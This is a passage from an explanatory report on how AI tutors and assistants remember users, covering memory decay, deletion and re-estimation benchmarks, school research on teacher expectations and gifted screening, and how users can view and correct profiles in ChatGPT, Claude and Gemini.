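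*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible rule, the Weibull curve. After t days, an entry's weight is exp(−(t/η)^κ), where η sets how long the entry lasts and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, the entry keeps 72 percent of its weight after 10 days and 14 percent after 60. If κ is 3, it keeps 96 percent after 10 days and almost nothing after 60. This second curve would suit a fact like "has exams this month".

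In this rule, t counts from the last time the system retrieved the entry. A tutor that looks up "weak at mathematics" before every daily lesson would keep it at about 97 percent of its full weight indefinitely. *FadeMem* (2026), another memory system, also bases decay partly on how often it uses a memory. Rules like these clear out unused entries, but they can preserve a false entry because it affects every lesson. An old judgement would fade only if t counted from the date of the evidence behind it.

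### Why a conclusion can outlive its source

Suppose the learner deletes the conversations from her bad week. If the tutor has already written "weak at mathematics" in a summary, the summary doesn't change. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that in a typical memory system, a language model writes new memories from the user's new messages and related old memories. In one test, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The system doesn't keep track of which memories paraphrase which messages, so it can't find all the copies when a user deletes something.

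Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether deleted information can still be recovered from summaries. They stored a message containing an invented secret code, built a summary that repeated the code, and deleted the message. A small language model could still give the code in about two-thirds of cases, but never did in matched runs where nobody had mentioned it. It also never gave the code after the researchers removed every summary that drew on the deleted message, or rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. However, the researchers had a complete record of which messages each summary came from, which real products may not have.

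Even deleting every copy may not be enough if other records support the same conclusion. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote long fictional conversations containing 456 secrets, such as that a company had hired a firm belonging to its finance chief's wife. Other messages revealed each secret only in combination, for example by naming the firm in one place and its owner in another. After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, a model that read the surviving evidence could still work out 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, this fell to between 39 and 76 percent, although three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average.

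Asking the assistant what it remembers was a poor way to check what was still stored. After this clean-up, the assistant in one memory system could find the answer to only 8 to 11 percent of the questions, but 41 to 46 percent of the secrets were still recoverable from the store.

Zhang and colleagues planted about eight pieces of evidence for each secret, which is more than many real secrets will leave. A judgement of ability usually rests on many answers, so it is more like the planted secrets. If the learner deletes only the entry "weak at mathematics", a background process could read the same wrong answers and write the entry again.

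These are privacy tests, which count a deletion as a failure if anyone could recover the information. But information can sustain a self-fulfilling expectation only if it still affects how the system treats the user. A line in the summary that the tutor reads before each lesson can lead it to make her lessons easier, while a copy in a backup it never reads has no effect on them. Deleting or rebuilding the summaries in use would therefore prevent much of the harm, even if the information wasn't completely erased.

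### What fills the gap

In the update model, forgetting moves the tutor's estimate from the old value towards its default for a new learner. The learner's true level was 70 and the profile put her at 50. If the default is 60, the average for her age, deleting the entry halves the error. If the default is 45 because of her name or school, deleting the entry increases the error.

The second case is a real risk, because the models in MirageBench guessed freely about users they knew little about. They guessed less when the known facts went against a stereotype, and deleting those facts would remove that protection. A girl whose profile records that she won a mathematics competition could lose more from deletion than a boy whom the tutor would assume to be good at mathematics anyway.

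*Route to Remember* (2026) gives a more direct example of forgetting that produces wrong answers. It tested a method that trains memories into a language model's weights, where older ones gradually fade. On the newest material, 60 percent of answers were correct, 33 percent were made up and 7 percent left the information out. On the oldest, 33 percent were correct, 52 percent were made up and 16 percent left the information out. The model mostly replaced lost information with false information. Most assistants store memories as text outside the model. Deleting a note there leaves no partial memory, but the model may still guess at what the note said.

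Deleting or expiring an entry also doesn't teach a learner what she missed because of it. If an AI tutor recorded that she was weak in a subject and gave her easy work for a year, her next test would show gaps, and the tutor would have good reason to write the same entry again.

### What a second year with the same teacher is worth

Schools offer a way to estimate what is lost in a fresh start. Most pupils change teachers every year, but some get the same one again, often because the teacher has moved up a grade or teaches several grades. If it helps that the teacher already knows them, these pupils should do better in the second year.

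Pupils learn slightly more when they have the same teacher for a second year. Hill and Jones (2018), in *A teacher who knows me*, found small gains in North Carolina primary schools after accounting for differences between teachers and between pupils. Iasevoli (2018), in *‘Looping’ With Students Boosts Learning, Especially for Kids of Color*, puts their estimates at 0.02 to 0.12 SD and compares this to moving an average pupil up one or two percentiles. That comparison fits only the lower end of the range, since 0.12 SD would be almost five percentiles.

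Later studies also point to the lower end. Hwang, Kisida and Koedel (2021), in *A familiar face*, used the same method on records of about 900,000 pupils in Indiana and found gains of 0.014 SD in mathematics and 0.015 SD in English. They describe their mathematics result as only slightly smaller than Hill and Jones's. They found no gain in the first year these pupils and teachers spent together, which suggests that schools had not simply kept the best-matched pairs together.

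Wedenoja, Papay and Kraft (2022), in *Second Time's the Charm?*, followed 1.3 million pupils in Tennessee in grades 3 to 11. They compared each pupil's results in years with a familiar teacher to their results in other years. With a familiar teacher, test scores were 0.02 SD higher and the chance of suspension was 1 percentage point (about a tenth) lower. The test-score gain was similar in schools with only one teacher for the grade and subject, where pupils and teachers could not choose each other.

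*Looping*, a study of mathematics classes in eight countries and regions, found that keeping a class with the same teacher had mostly small associations with pupils' results, behaviour and relationships. It concludes that schools should neither avoid the practice nor insist on it. The study is weaker evidence than the American records because many of its schools and teachers were not randomly sampled and its tests were only about six weeks apart.

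The studies differ on who benefits. In Tennessee, the gains in test scores went mainly to pupils in the top half of the class. In Indiana, the lowest-scoring third gained about 0.04 SD more than the highest-scoring third. It is therefore unclear whether learners with poor records would lose more or less than others from a fresh start.

An average gain near 0.02 SD could hide harm from a teacher's lasting opinions. If a teacher overrates one pupil and underrates another for a second year, the first may gain about as much as the second loses, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. The gain may also come partly from things a stored profile can't provide, such as pupils getting used to their teachers. Wedenoja and colleagues can't separate that from teachers learning how to teach their pupils. But familiarity may correct low expectations. According to Marshall's (2019) summary,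 *The Benefits of Students Staying with the Same Teacher for Two Years*, one of Hill and Jones's explanations is that teachers see more potential in pupils they know better.

### Hiding earlier results from teachers

A school could keep a pupil's teacher but hide the pupil's record from them. Whether this would help depends on how teachers use earlier results. *Stuck in Place?*, a field experiment, contrasts two possibilities. Teachers may treat a pupil's reputation as a temporary signal and revise their view when they see the pupil's work, or the reputation may bias how they see that work. Hiding the record would make little lasting difference in the first case but could matter a great deal in the second.

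*Accuracy and Updating*, a registered trial, is designed to test whether grading errors caused by a label shrink or grow as a teacher marks more of the same pupil's work. *Exploring the Influence of Anonymity and Prior-Performance on Teacher Grading Behavior* describes a randomised trial that varies what teachers know about a pupil's identity and earlier performance. Both trials examine how teachers judge pupils, so they can detect perceptual bias but can't show whether pupils learn more when schools withhold their records.

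In Raudenbush's comparison, false information had a larger effect on teachers who had known their pupils for two weeks or less. Hiding old results for the first few weeks might therefore give pupils much of the protection of a fresh start, while letting teachers consult the record later. An AI tutor could do the same at the start of each school year.

### How well AI memory systems forget

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests whether systems stop using information that a user has changed or withdrawn. It simulates conversations with ten invented users over a week, a month and three months. Each answer earns credit for including current information and loses credit for relying on outdated information. For example, suppose half of the marking criteria concern outdated facts. An answer that includes 80 percent of the current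 facts it needs but also uses half of the outdated ones scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55.

The table shows results for six memory systems. The scores add up three tasks, for a maximum of 300.

| Memory system | Score before penalty, one week | Points lost to outdated memory | Score before penalty, three months | Points lost to outdated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 118.0 | 9.1 | 118.6 | 37.9 |
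| LangMem | 173.0 | 23.0 | 127.4 | 43.4 |
| Mem-0 | 119.4 | 10.4 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| MemoBase | 154.4 | 23.8 | 93.7 | 31.9 |
| MemoryOS | 155.2 | 20.6 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| Nemori | 159.4 | 22.8 | 106.8 | 26.3 |

Every system lost more points to outdated information over three months than over one week. A-Mem is the clearest case, because its score would not have declined on a test that measured only remembering. Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 bad recommendations from the system that performed best at recommending, and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. In one, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

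All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to write their answers, so newer products may do better. But Memora's users mention their changes in conversation, whereas a learner who has caught up on fractions at school may never tell her tutor. Nothing would then prompt the tutor to delete the old entry.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about a user and then asked them questions. The median model failed on 53 percent of questions where it should have ignored an irrelevant memory, and on about 97 percent of those where it should have avoided deferring to the user's stored beliefs. These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a question as failed if any one of three answers to it went wrong.

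They then showed the models only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question's. The strictest setting reduced failures from irrelevant memories from 50 percent to zero, and failures from stored beliefs from 88 to 14 percent. But on questions that needed a memory, failures rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another model choose the relevant memories reduced failures from irrelevant memories only to 31 percent, but raised failures on questions that needed a memory only from 19 to 27 percent. It barely changed deference to stored beliefs. These filters hide memories without deleting them, but permanently deleting the same memories would cause at least as many failures on questions that need them.

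Decay rules involve the same trade-off. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which a forgetting curve kept the memory small and quick to search but substantially lowered performance. *FadeMem*, which lets different memories fade at different rates, cut storage by 45 percent and kept critical information better than the systems it was compared with. Neither result shows whether the faded memories were false, which would matter to a learner whom the system had labelled wrongly.

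### What should expire

Forgetting some kinds of information does more harm than forgetting others, so a single expiry date for a whole profile makes little sense. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) presents a system in which separate memories decay at different rates, and tests it on 909 simulated user histories labeled with how long each fact stays valid.

Inferred traits should expire first. An AI tutor's note that a student is "weak at mathematics" may be false from the start, and if it is true, the student's new work will soon show it again. The tutor should also remove the trait from its summaries, or it will copy it back into the user model.

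Old results should stop affecting lessons after a while, even if the system keeps them. A record such as "four out of ten on fractions, first week" stays accurate and could help a teacher see how far the learner has come, but it is a poor reason to give her easy problems in March. A remark like "I'm hopeless at maths" should expire in the same way, even though the learner said it herself.

An AI system should remember a user's stated needs until the user changes them. If an AI tutor forgets that a learner is blind and uses a screen reader, her next lesson will be unusable, and she will have to disclose her disability again. The tutor also can't safely infer her disability. Some needs are temporary, such as extra time while a broken wrist heals, so the tutor could occasionally ask whether an old one still applies.

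No study has compared a profile that expires in this way with one that keeps everything. The case for this kind of expiry rests on the small average benefit of familiarity in schools, the large harm from losing needed memories in PersistBench, and the fact that a tutor can replace a lost judgement of ability by setting a few problems but has to ask about a lost accommodation.

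## Re-estimation: judging the person again from new evidence

Forgetting can remove a tutor's false entry "weak at mathematics", but it doesn't show how good the learner is at the subject. That requires re-estimation, which means judging her again from new evidence that does not depend on the old profile. Ordinary updating uses whatever results come in, including results on easy work the tutor set because of the old profile.

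An old judgement can distort new evidence by affecting who takes a test, which questions they get or how someone marks their answers. Schools have mostly tried to fix the first problem, because a teacher who thinks little of a pupil is unlikely to put her forward for a test.

### Testing every child

Many American school districts run programmes for "gifted" children and usually test only those whom a parent or teacher nominates. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large Florida district that stopped relying on nominations alone. To qualify, children needed an IQ of 130, or 116 if they came from a low-income family or were still learning English. Even with the lower threshold, Black and Hispanic pupils made up 60 percent of third-graders but only 28 percent of those in the programme.

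Starting in spring 2005, every second-grader took a nonverbal reasoning test that lasted less than an hour. A high score made the child eligible for a full IQ test with a psychologist. The IQ thresholds stayed the same, so lower standards could not explain any increase in gifted pupils.

| Third-graders | Gifted before screening | Gifted after screening | Change in odds, adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
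| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |
| Disadvantaged | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
| Not disadvantaged | 5.1% | 6.6% | No significant change |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | No significant change |

The disadvantaged children found only by the screening had about the same average IQ as those who would have got in anyway, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. But they scored 0.35 SD lower on the state's school tests. Parents and teachers had apparently seen their modest schoolwork and not suspected a high IQ.

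The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of gifted pupils had fallen back to its old level, so years of screening had not noticeably improved nominations. The study covers one district, but a general trend doesn't explain the rise, because the average change in 22 other large Florida districts was close to zero.

### What happened to the pupils who got in

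Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2026), in *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students*, followed about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils in the district and compared those with IQs just above the programme's cut-off of 116 with those just below it. Among boys, the programme raised the share who finished high school on time and went straight to college from 46 to 74 percent. Among girls, the share rose from 74 to 79 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

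The programme had no detectable effect on test scores, but boys in it took harder courses. Seventy-one percent finished a first algebra course before high school, compared with 42 percent of similar boys outside the programme, and their mathematics grades were higher too. When they entered middle school, 92 percent of boys in the programme also said that staff had helped them choose challenging courses, compared with 48 percent of the others. The effect was largest for boys who had said in third grade that they didn't much enjoy learning at school. Three-quarters of those in the programme went to college, compared with one in ten of those outside it, though this comparison uses only a small part of the sample.

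These results show the value of getting into the programme, but not that the IQ test measured children's ability correctly. A boy with an IQ of 117, above the cut-off, was much more likely to go to college than a boy with an IQ of 113, although the two were about equally able. The new judgement therefore worked much like a self-fulfilling expectation. Screening finds children whom adults have overlooked, but any fixed cut-off treats some very similar children very differently. The sample also includes children who got in through nominations, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for those found only by screening.

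The kind of test matters as well. Card and Giuliano (2014), in *Does Gifted Education Work?*, found that separate gifted classes did not improve reading or mathematics results at the end of fourth grade for children who qualified by IQ, but did improve both for children admitted on past test scores. A tutor assessing whether a learner is ready for harder fractions should therefore test her on harder fractions rather than on general reasoning.

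### Enrolling high scorers automatically

Some districts re-estimate pupils from scores they already have. Under automatic enrolment, they place any pupil with a high enough score in an advanced course without requiring a recommendation. Education Commission of the States' *Expanding Advanced Course Auto-Enrollment in Texas and Washington* (2025) describes this practice as increasingly common.

In 2010 Wake County, North Carolina, began recommending faster mathematics courses to pupils whose earlier test scores gave them at least a 70 percent chance of passing algebra. About four-fifths of pupils met this standard. *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of middle-school pupils in these courses rose from 40 to nearly 70 percent in two years. Among pupils with similar scores, the gap in placement between low-income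 and other pupils shrank by two-thirds, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant.

Dougherty and colleagues then compared pupils just above and below the 70 percent line, who were weaker than most of the district. Those who moved up mostly got Cs and Ds in the harder courses, and moving up had no clear effect on their test scores. About a third of the pupils still on the faster track left it each year. But one in seven stayed long enough to take Precalculus by eleventh grade, and the share planning to attend a four-year college rose by more than 20 percentage points. Girls and pupils from better-off families were much more likely to stay on the track, while moving up barely raised Precalculus enrolment among boys and low-income pupils. Some of the benefit may have come from having new classmates, whose earlier scores were about 0.8 SD higher.

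Moving everyone up regardless of their scores has worked less well. Dougherty and colleagues cite research that found that the grades and test scores of Chicago's stronger pupils fell after the city began requiring all ninth-graders to take algebra in 1997. When two other North Carolina districts moved algebra to eighth grade, the weakest pupils' course results suffered most.

In 2019, Dallas switched to automatic enrolment for pupils who scored roughly in the top half of the state in fifth grade. In *Closing the Gaps*, Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller compared Dallas with a weighted average of three similar Texas districts. They estimate that the policy raised the share of pupils taking algebra before high school from 23.6 to 37 percent. The increase was 16.4 percentage points for Hispanic pupils, 6.8 for white pupils and 5.8 for Black pupils. One reason Black pupils gained least is that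 only 38 percent of them reached the qualifying score, compared with 59 percent of Hispanic and 72 percent of white pupils.

The Dallas figures suggest a limit to re-estimation. A test score doesn't depend on what this year's teacher thinks of a pupil, but it still reflects what earlier teachers taught her. If she is behind because of past low expectations, she needs teaching more than another test.

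Automatic enrolment in Washington State increased the number of prepared pupils taking advanced courses, according to *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools*, which covers two studies by AIR, an American research institute. Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils gained most, and grades and graduation rates held steady. But the policy had no significant effect on whether pupils went to college or stayed there. AIR suggests that a change in grades 11 and 12 may come too late to alter pupils' plans.

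AIR also ran a randomised trial in 110 schools of a tool that only told pupils, families and counsellors that a pupil was ready for advanced work. The tool did not increase the share of pupils taking advanced courses in tenth grade, except among those still learning English. It raised the share who planned to take one in eleventh grade by 22 to 24 percentage points. An AI tutor that notices a learner's progress will probably help her more by setting harder problems than by telling her they are available.

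### A test that can only raise the recommendation

The rules in force in 2020 required a school to reconsider a teacher's track recommendation if the pupil scored high on the Dutch national test that de Ree and colleagues used, though the school didn't have to change the recommendation. A low score had no consequences.

In *Schrappen eindtoets groep 8 kan ongelijkheid vergroten*, a 2020 briefing on the likely effects of cancelling the test, Swart, Visser and colleagues report that about a third of pupils qualified for reconsideration in 2018. Schools raised the recommendation for fewer than a quarter of them. In a typical year, schools raised the recommendations of about 8 percent of all pupils. Children from low-income families qualified more often than others, but schools were less likely to raise their recommendations when they did.

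Teachers may have had good reasons for ignoring many of the scores, but the scores probably contained information that the schools had not used. An earlier analysis by CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, found that pupils who qualified but kept their original recommendation changed level more often in secondary school. De Ree's study found that the pupils who did move up generally kept their places.

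When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the test. Swart and colleagues estimated that about 14,000 pupils would miss out on a higher recommendation. In December the education minister told parliament that recommendations were lower on average than in earlier years, and that pupils had started secondary school at a lower level (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Basis- en Voortgezet Onderwijs en Media*, 2020). The fall was larger for disadvantaged pupils and for those outside the cities. Van Eck and Schel (2021), in *Rapport wegvallen eindtoets en verplichte schoolsluitingen 2020-2021*, also attribute the lower recommendations to the lost chance to have them revised. Lost lessons are an unlikely explanation, because teachers had to make their recommendations by 1 March, before the schools closed.

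The minister had asked secondary schools to be generous, and more pupils than usual started above their recommended level. But these pupils came mainly from better-off families, whereas poorer pupils had more often qualified for reconsideration when there was a test, so generosity without new evidence helped the wrong group. An AI tutor might make a similar mistake if it moved learners up because they or their parents asked, rather than because a test showed they were ready.

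### When a new remark makes an old memory wrong

An AI assistant may receive new evidence about a user without recognising that it changes anything. A user might say that she cycles to work and, months later, mention that she has broken her leg. She hasn't said that she no longer cycles, but a sensible assistant would stop suggesting bike routes for a while.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a benchmark released in May, wrote 400 such conflicts and hid each in a long history of unrelated conversations. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, like the broken leg. The researchers asked three questions about each conflict:

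- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides every day".
- An ordinary request that mentions neither remark, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

A language model marked the answers and agreed with human judges 96 percent of the time. The table averages the results for the two kinds of conflict.

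| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Every model did badly when the question assumed the old fact, even if it could answer correctly when asked directly. So if a learner who has come to share her tutor's opinion of her writes "I'm bad at fractions, so give me easy ones", the tutor may go along with her despite having evidence of her progress. Conflicts were also harder when the model had to infer that a change in one fact affected another. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 percent when both remarks concerned the same fact and 69 percent when they did not.

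The process can break down when new evidence arrives, as it did in the memory system LightMem. LightMem usually found the old entry that a new remark should have changed, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory with nothing to mark which was current, so LightMem often gave the outdated answer even though it found the new evidence for more than three-quarters of the direct questions.

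Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a prototype, to settle such conflicts when new information arrives. A language model checks the old entries that the information might affect, even indirectly, as when a house move changes a commute. It then keeps each entry, replaces it, marks it as out of date or marks the user's current situation as unknown. The assistant can rely only on entries that are still current when answering the user. With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 9 to 68 percent.

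CUPMEM did much worse on ordinary requests, which make up most of what people ask an assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it by 25 points on these. The researchers designed both the prototype and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour CUPMEM, and companies have since released stronger models. The option to mark something as unknown is still a good idea for a tutor, because it gives the tutor a reason to find out a student's level instead of setting easy work on the basis of a "weak at mathematics" label.

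### Why a trip is easier to update than an ability

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory on questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the 2025 system answered 52.2 percent correctly and the 2026 system 75.1 percent. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026) gives 9.4 percent for the 2024 system, which used only saved notes. The 2024 figure is less certain because the same article states that OpenAI published no separate result for 2025, although The Decoder reports one.

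The improvement is large, but it concerns the easiest kind of change. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, which requires only knowing the date. The other example, a birthday party planned for the following Saturday, also has a date.

A record that a learner is weak at mathematics has no set date on which it stops being true. She may master fractions in a week or still struggle with them a year later, so the record's age shows only that it might be wrong. The same is true of a judgement that someone is impatient or dislikes criticism. Changing "is weak at mathematics" to "was weak at mathematics in September" would describe the evidence accurately, but the tutor would still have to choose her next problem without knowing whether she has improved.

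### Getting fresh evidence from a tutor

The strictest way to re-estimate a learner is a periodic blind assessment. Every few weeks, the tutor sets a short test that doesn't depend on her profile. The marker must not see the profile either, so a developer can use a fixed answer key or a separate model without access to memory. If the test adapts to her answers, it should start from the middle of the syllabus rather than from her old level.

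A less disruptive method is to occasionally give her a task above her estimated level, perhaps one problem in ten. The evidence comes in more slowly, but she doesn't have to stop for a test.

Suppose 1,000 learners have the entry "weak at mathematics", and it is false for 100 of them. The tutor can't tell them apart from their easy work, but on harder problems the 100 underrated learners get 70 percent right and the other 900 get 30 percent. The tutor gives everyone ten harder problems and moves up anyone who solves at least six. On average, this moves up 85 of the 100 underrated learners. It also moves up about 43 of the 900 by mistake, but their wrong answers on the harder work will soon reveal the error.

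If each problem takes three minutes, the test takes each learner half an hour and all of them 500 hours, or about six hours for each underrated learner the tutor finds. Cutting the test to five problems, with a pass mark of four, would halve the time but find only 53 of the 100. Spending six hours across a dozen learners seems reasonable to spare one of them a year of work that is too easy, especially since people also learn something from attempting hard problems.

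Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, adjusts the amount of testing to how uncertain the tutor's estimates are. The tutor chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. If the tutor estimates a 10 percent chance that a learner is underrated and would learn most from harder problems, it sets her a harder problem about one time in ten. If she solves four of the first five harder problems, the success rates above raise the chance that she is underrated to 59 percent, and the tutor sets harder problems more than half the time. If she solves only one of the five, the chance falls below 1 percent and the tutor returns to setting mostly easier ones.

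One weakness of the method is that the amount of testing depends on the old profile. If the tutor wrongly assigns 99.9 percent probability to its entry, it will set a harder problem only about once in a thousand. A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum share of harder problems. The tutor should also lower that probability as its evidence ages, or it will miss a learner who improves later. And it has to define the "best" problem as the one that teaches her most, because easy problems will always score best if it counts correct answers instead.

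The test may be worst for learners whose low entry is correct. They will get about seven of the ten harder problems wrong, which could discourage those who already doubt themselves. The tutor could spread the problems over several lessons, explain that they are meant to be difficult, and adopt the Dutch rule that a bad result changes nothing. The test would then not identify learners the tutor had overrated, but their mistakes in ordinary lessons would.

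## Contestability: whether users can see and correct their profile

Contestability is the user's practical ability to see, dispute and change a profile or its consequences. It lets a learner start correcting a false entry herself, whereas a blind test can correct it only if the tutor's developer chooses to run one. The learner may also know things the tutor doesn't, such as her latest school exam result or that she had a cold in her first week.

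To correct a mistake that an AI tutor has recorded about her, a student has to know that the tutor keeps a profile, see the entry, recognise that it is wrong, find a way to change it, and then check that her lessons change too. If 70 percent of users managed each of these five steps, independently of the others, only about 17 percent would manage all of them.

### Knowing that a profile exists

Some users don't know that their assistant remembers them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. A substantial group thought it lasted only for a single conversation. Users who believe this may open a new chat to clear up a misunderstanding, but that doesn't change a stored profile. Others thought memory meant adding their conversations to the model's training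 data. One person was unsure whether a memory function existed, and another, an AI researcher, had never used it. The sample is small and the interviews are more than a year old, so awareness may have improved.

Users had little reason to check ChatGPT's saved memories, because they had rarely asked for them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95 percent of the memory entries followed no request to remember anything, almost the same share as in the mostly European and American sample of Dash and colleagues. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, so the result probably doesn't depend on one language or a narrow list of phrases.

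Zaman and Hoque also found that ChatGPT recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, much as the tutor turned one bad week into "weak at mathematics". A user who asked about a few nights of poor sleep would have no reason to check whether ChatGPT had recorded her as an insomniac.

If users allow Claude to remember sensitive topics, it shows them a notice each time it saves something about one. Anthropic describes no such notice for ordinary subjects, which would include schoolwork.

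### What users can see and change

All three large assistants now have a page where users can read and correct at least part of their profile.

| Assistant | What the user can see | How she can change it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of its memory, and sometimes a list of sources below an answer | Type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or ask ChatGPT not to mention it | Details missing from the summary, and the original chats, files and emails |
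| Claude | A list of topics, each with a short file | Edit or delete a file, or tell Claude what to change | The original chats, which Claude can search on paid plans |
| Gemini | A memory summary, for eligible users | Add, correct or delete details | Material in connected apps |

Claude's page comes closest to showing the whole profile. According to Anthropic, it lists everything Claude remembers, and a correction to one file applies to every later conversation. But users can't keep memory on in ordinary chats and off in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026).

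ChatGPT's summary is less complete. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A learner could therefore read the whole summary, find nothing about mathematics, and still get easier explanations because of an old chat. The list of sources below an answer may help her find that chat, which she can then delete or mark as irrelevant, but OpenAI warns that this list may also be incomplete.

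ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. This helps someone who is tired of hearing about an old relationship. But if the entry kept affecting the learner's lessons, the option would be bad for her, because she would lose the remarks that could have alerted her to it.

An edit may also fail without explanation. In *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that none of the items in the summary appeared to change after they used the update field. The user couldn't tell whether the field was meant for corrections or only for questions. One complaint can't show how common the problem is.

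If Gemini doesn't store the conclusions it draws from a user's email or photos, she has no entry to correct. She can delete a misleading email, but Google says changes in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

### Checking that the treatment has changed

None of the three companies describes a way for users to see how a particular entry changed an answer. Users can make a rough comparison by asking the same question with and without the profile. ChatGPT users can choose an unpersonalised temporary chat before they start, Claude users can pause memory, and Google is gradually adding a switch that turns off Gemini's Personal Intelligence for a single chat.

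A learner who compares a model's answers with and without the profile would have to repeat the request many times, because the answers vary even when the profile stays the same. The comparison also removes the whole profile, so the learner can't tell which entry made the difference.

A developer who had tested whether a single profile entry lowers the level of work a learner is offered could show her the result. The message "We start you two levels lower because of your work in September" would give her something specific to dispute, which "You are working on your mathematics" would not, even if both came from the same entry.

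### Recognising a false inference

Monteiro and colleagues built a research tool, the Reflective Layer, that shows people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. Each inference comes with a confidence rating and links to the messages it is based on. For instance, a request for help with a sick-leave email led to the inference, rated at 78 percent confidence, that the user may feel pressure to work while ill.

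Eighteen regular ChatGPT users examined 215 inferences about themselves. They were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or distorted, or because they didn't want the system to know it or use it that way even though it was accurate. Some wanted errors corrected or removed, while others would accept an accurate inference if they could limit who used it. A tool generated these plausible inferences for the study, so they may differ from what ChatGPT had stored.

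Users can easily spot factual errors in their profile, such as a brother they don't have or a sport they don't play. Judging their own ability is harder, and a learner who has just had a bad week may accept "weak at mathematics" without question. If the entry linked to its evidence, she could see that it was based on five days in September. She could then dispute whether five days were enough to judge her by, which is easier than proving that she is good at mathematics.

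### Learner models that students can question

Researchers have worked on letting students see and correct their profiles in tutoring software since the 1990s. An open learner model is the software's record of what a student knows, which the student can inspect. Some designs only let the student view the record, while others let her edit it directly, justify a change by answering a test question, or negotiate changes with the software.

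Mr Collins, a Portuguese grammar tutor that Susan Bull and Helen Pain described in 1995, used an early negotiated model. It recorded the student's confidence that she understood a rule alongside the program's own confidence rating. If the two differed, she could ask for the reasons behind the program's rating, defend her own or take a short test. The test is a good way to handle a dispute about ability because it produces new evidence, so the outcome doesn't depend on how well she argues.

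Most of the better experiments tested models that students could see but not correct. In a 2002 study, Antonija Mitrovic and Brent Martin added simple progress bars to SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database query language. Less able students who saw the bars improved significantly, and more able students who saw them gave up on fewer problems than those who didn't.

Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven ran two classroom experiments, published in 2017, with 302 American pupils in grades 7 and 8 who were learning to solve equations. In the smaller experiment, pupils learned more if the tutor showed them its estimates of their skills and asked them to assess themselves. In the larger one, this helped only when the pupils also shared control over which problems they did next. The two results differ, so they only suggest that seeing a profile is most useful to a learner who can act on it.

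Alice Kerly and Susan Bull reported in 2008 that primary-school children's views of their own knowledge moved closer to a tutoring system's when they could inspect its model of them, and closer still when they could discuss the model with a chatbot. This agreement shows better self-assessment only if the model is accurate. Otherwise, the children may simply have accepted a false profile. A study of contestability therefore needs an independent test of what each learner knows.

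There is much less evidence on how often students challenge these models, or how often they are right to do so. Most systems that allow negotiation have been small research prototypes, whose users were study participants who knew the model was meant to be questioned. Ordinary users would probably challenge a profile less often.

### Who uses a right to appeal

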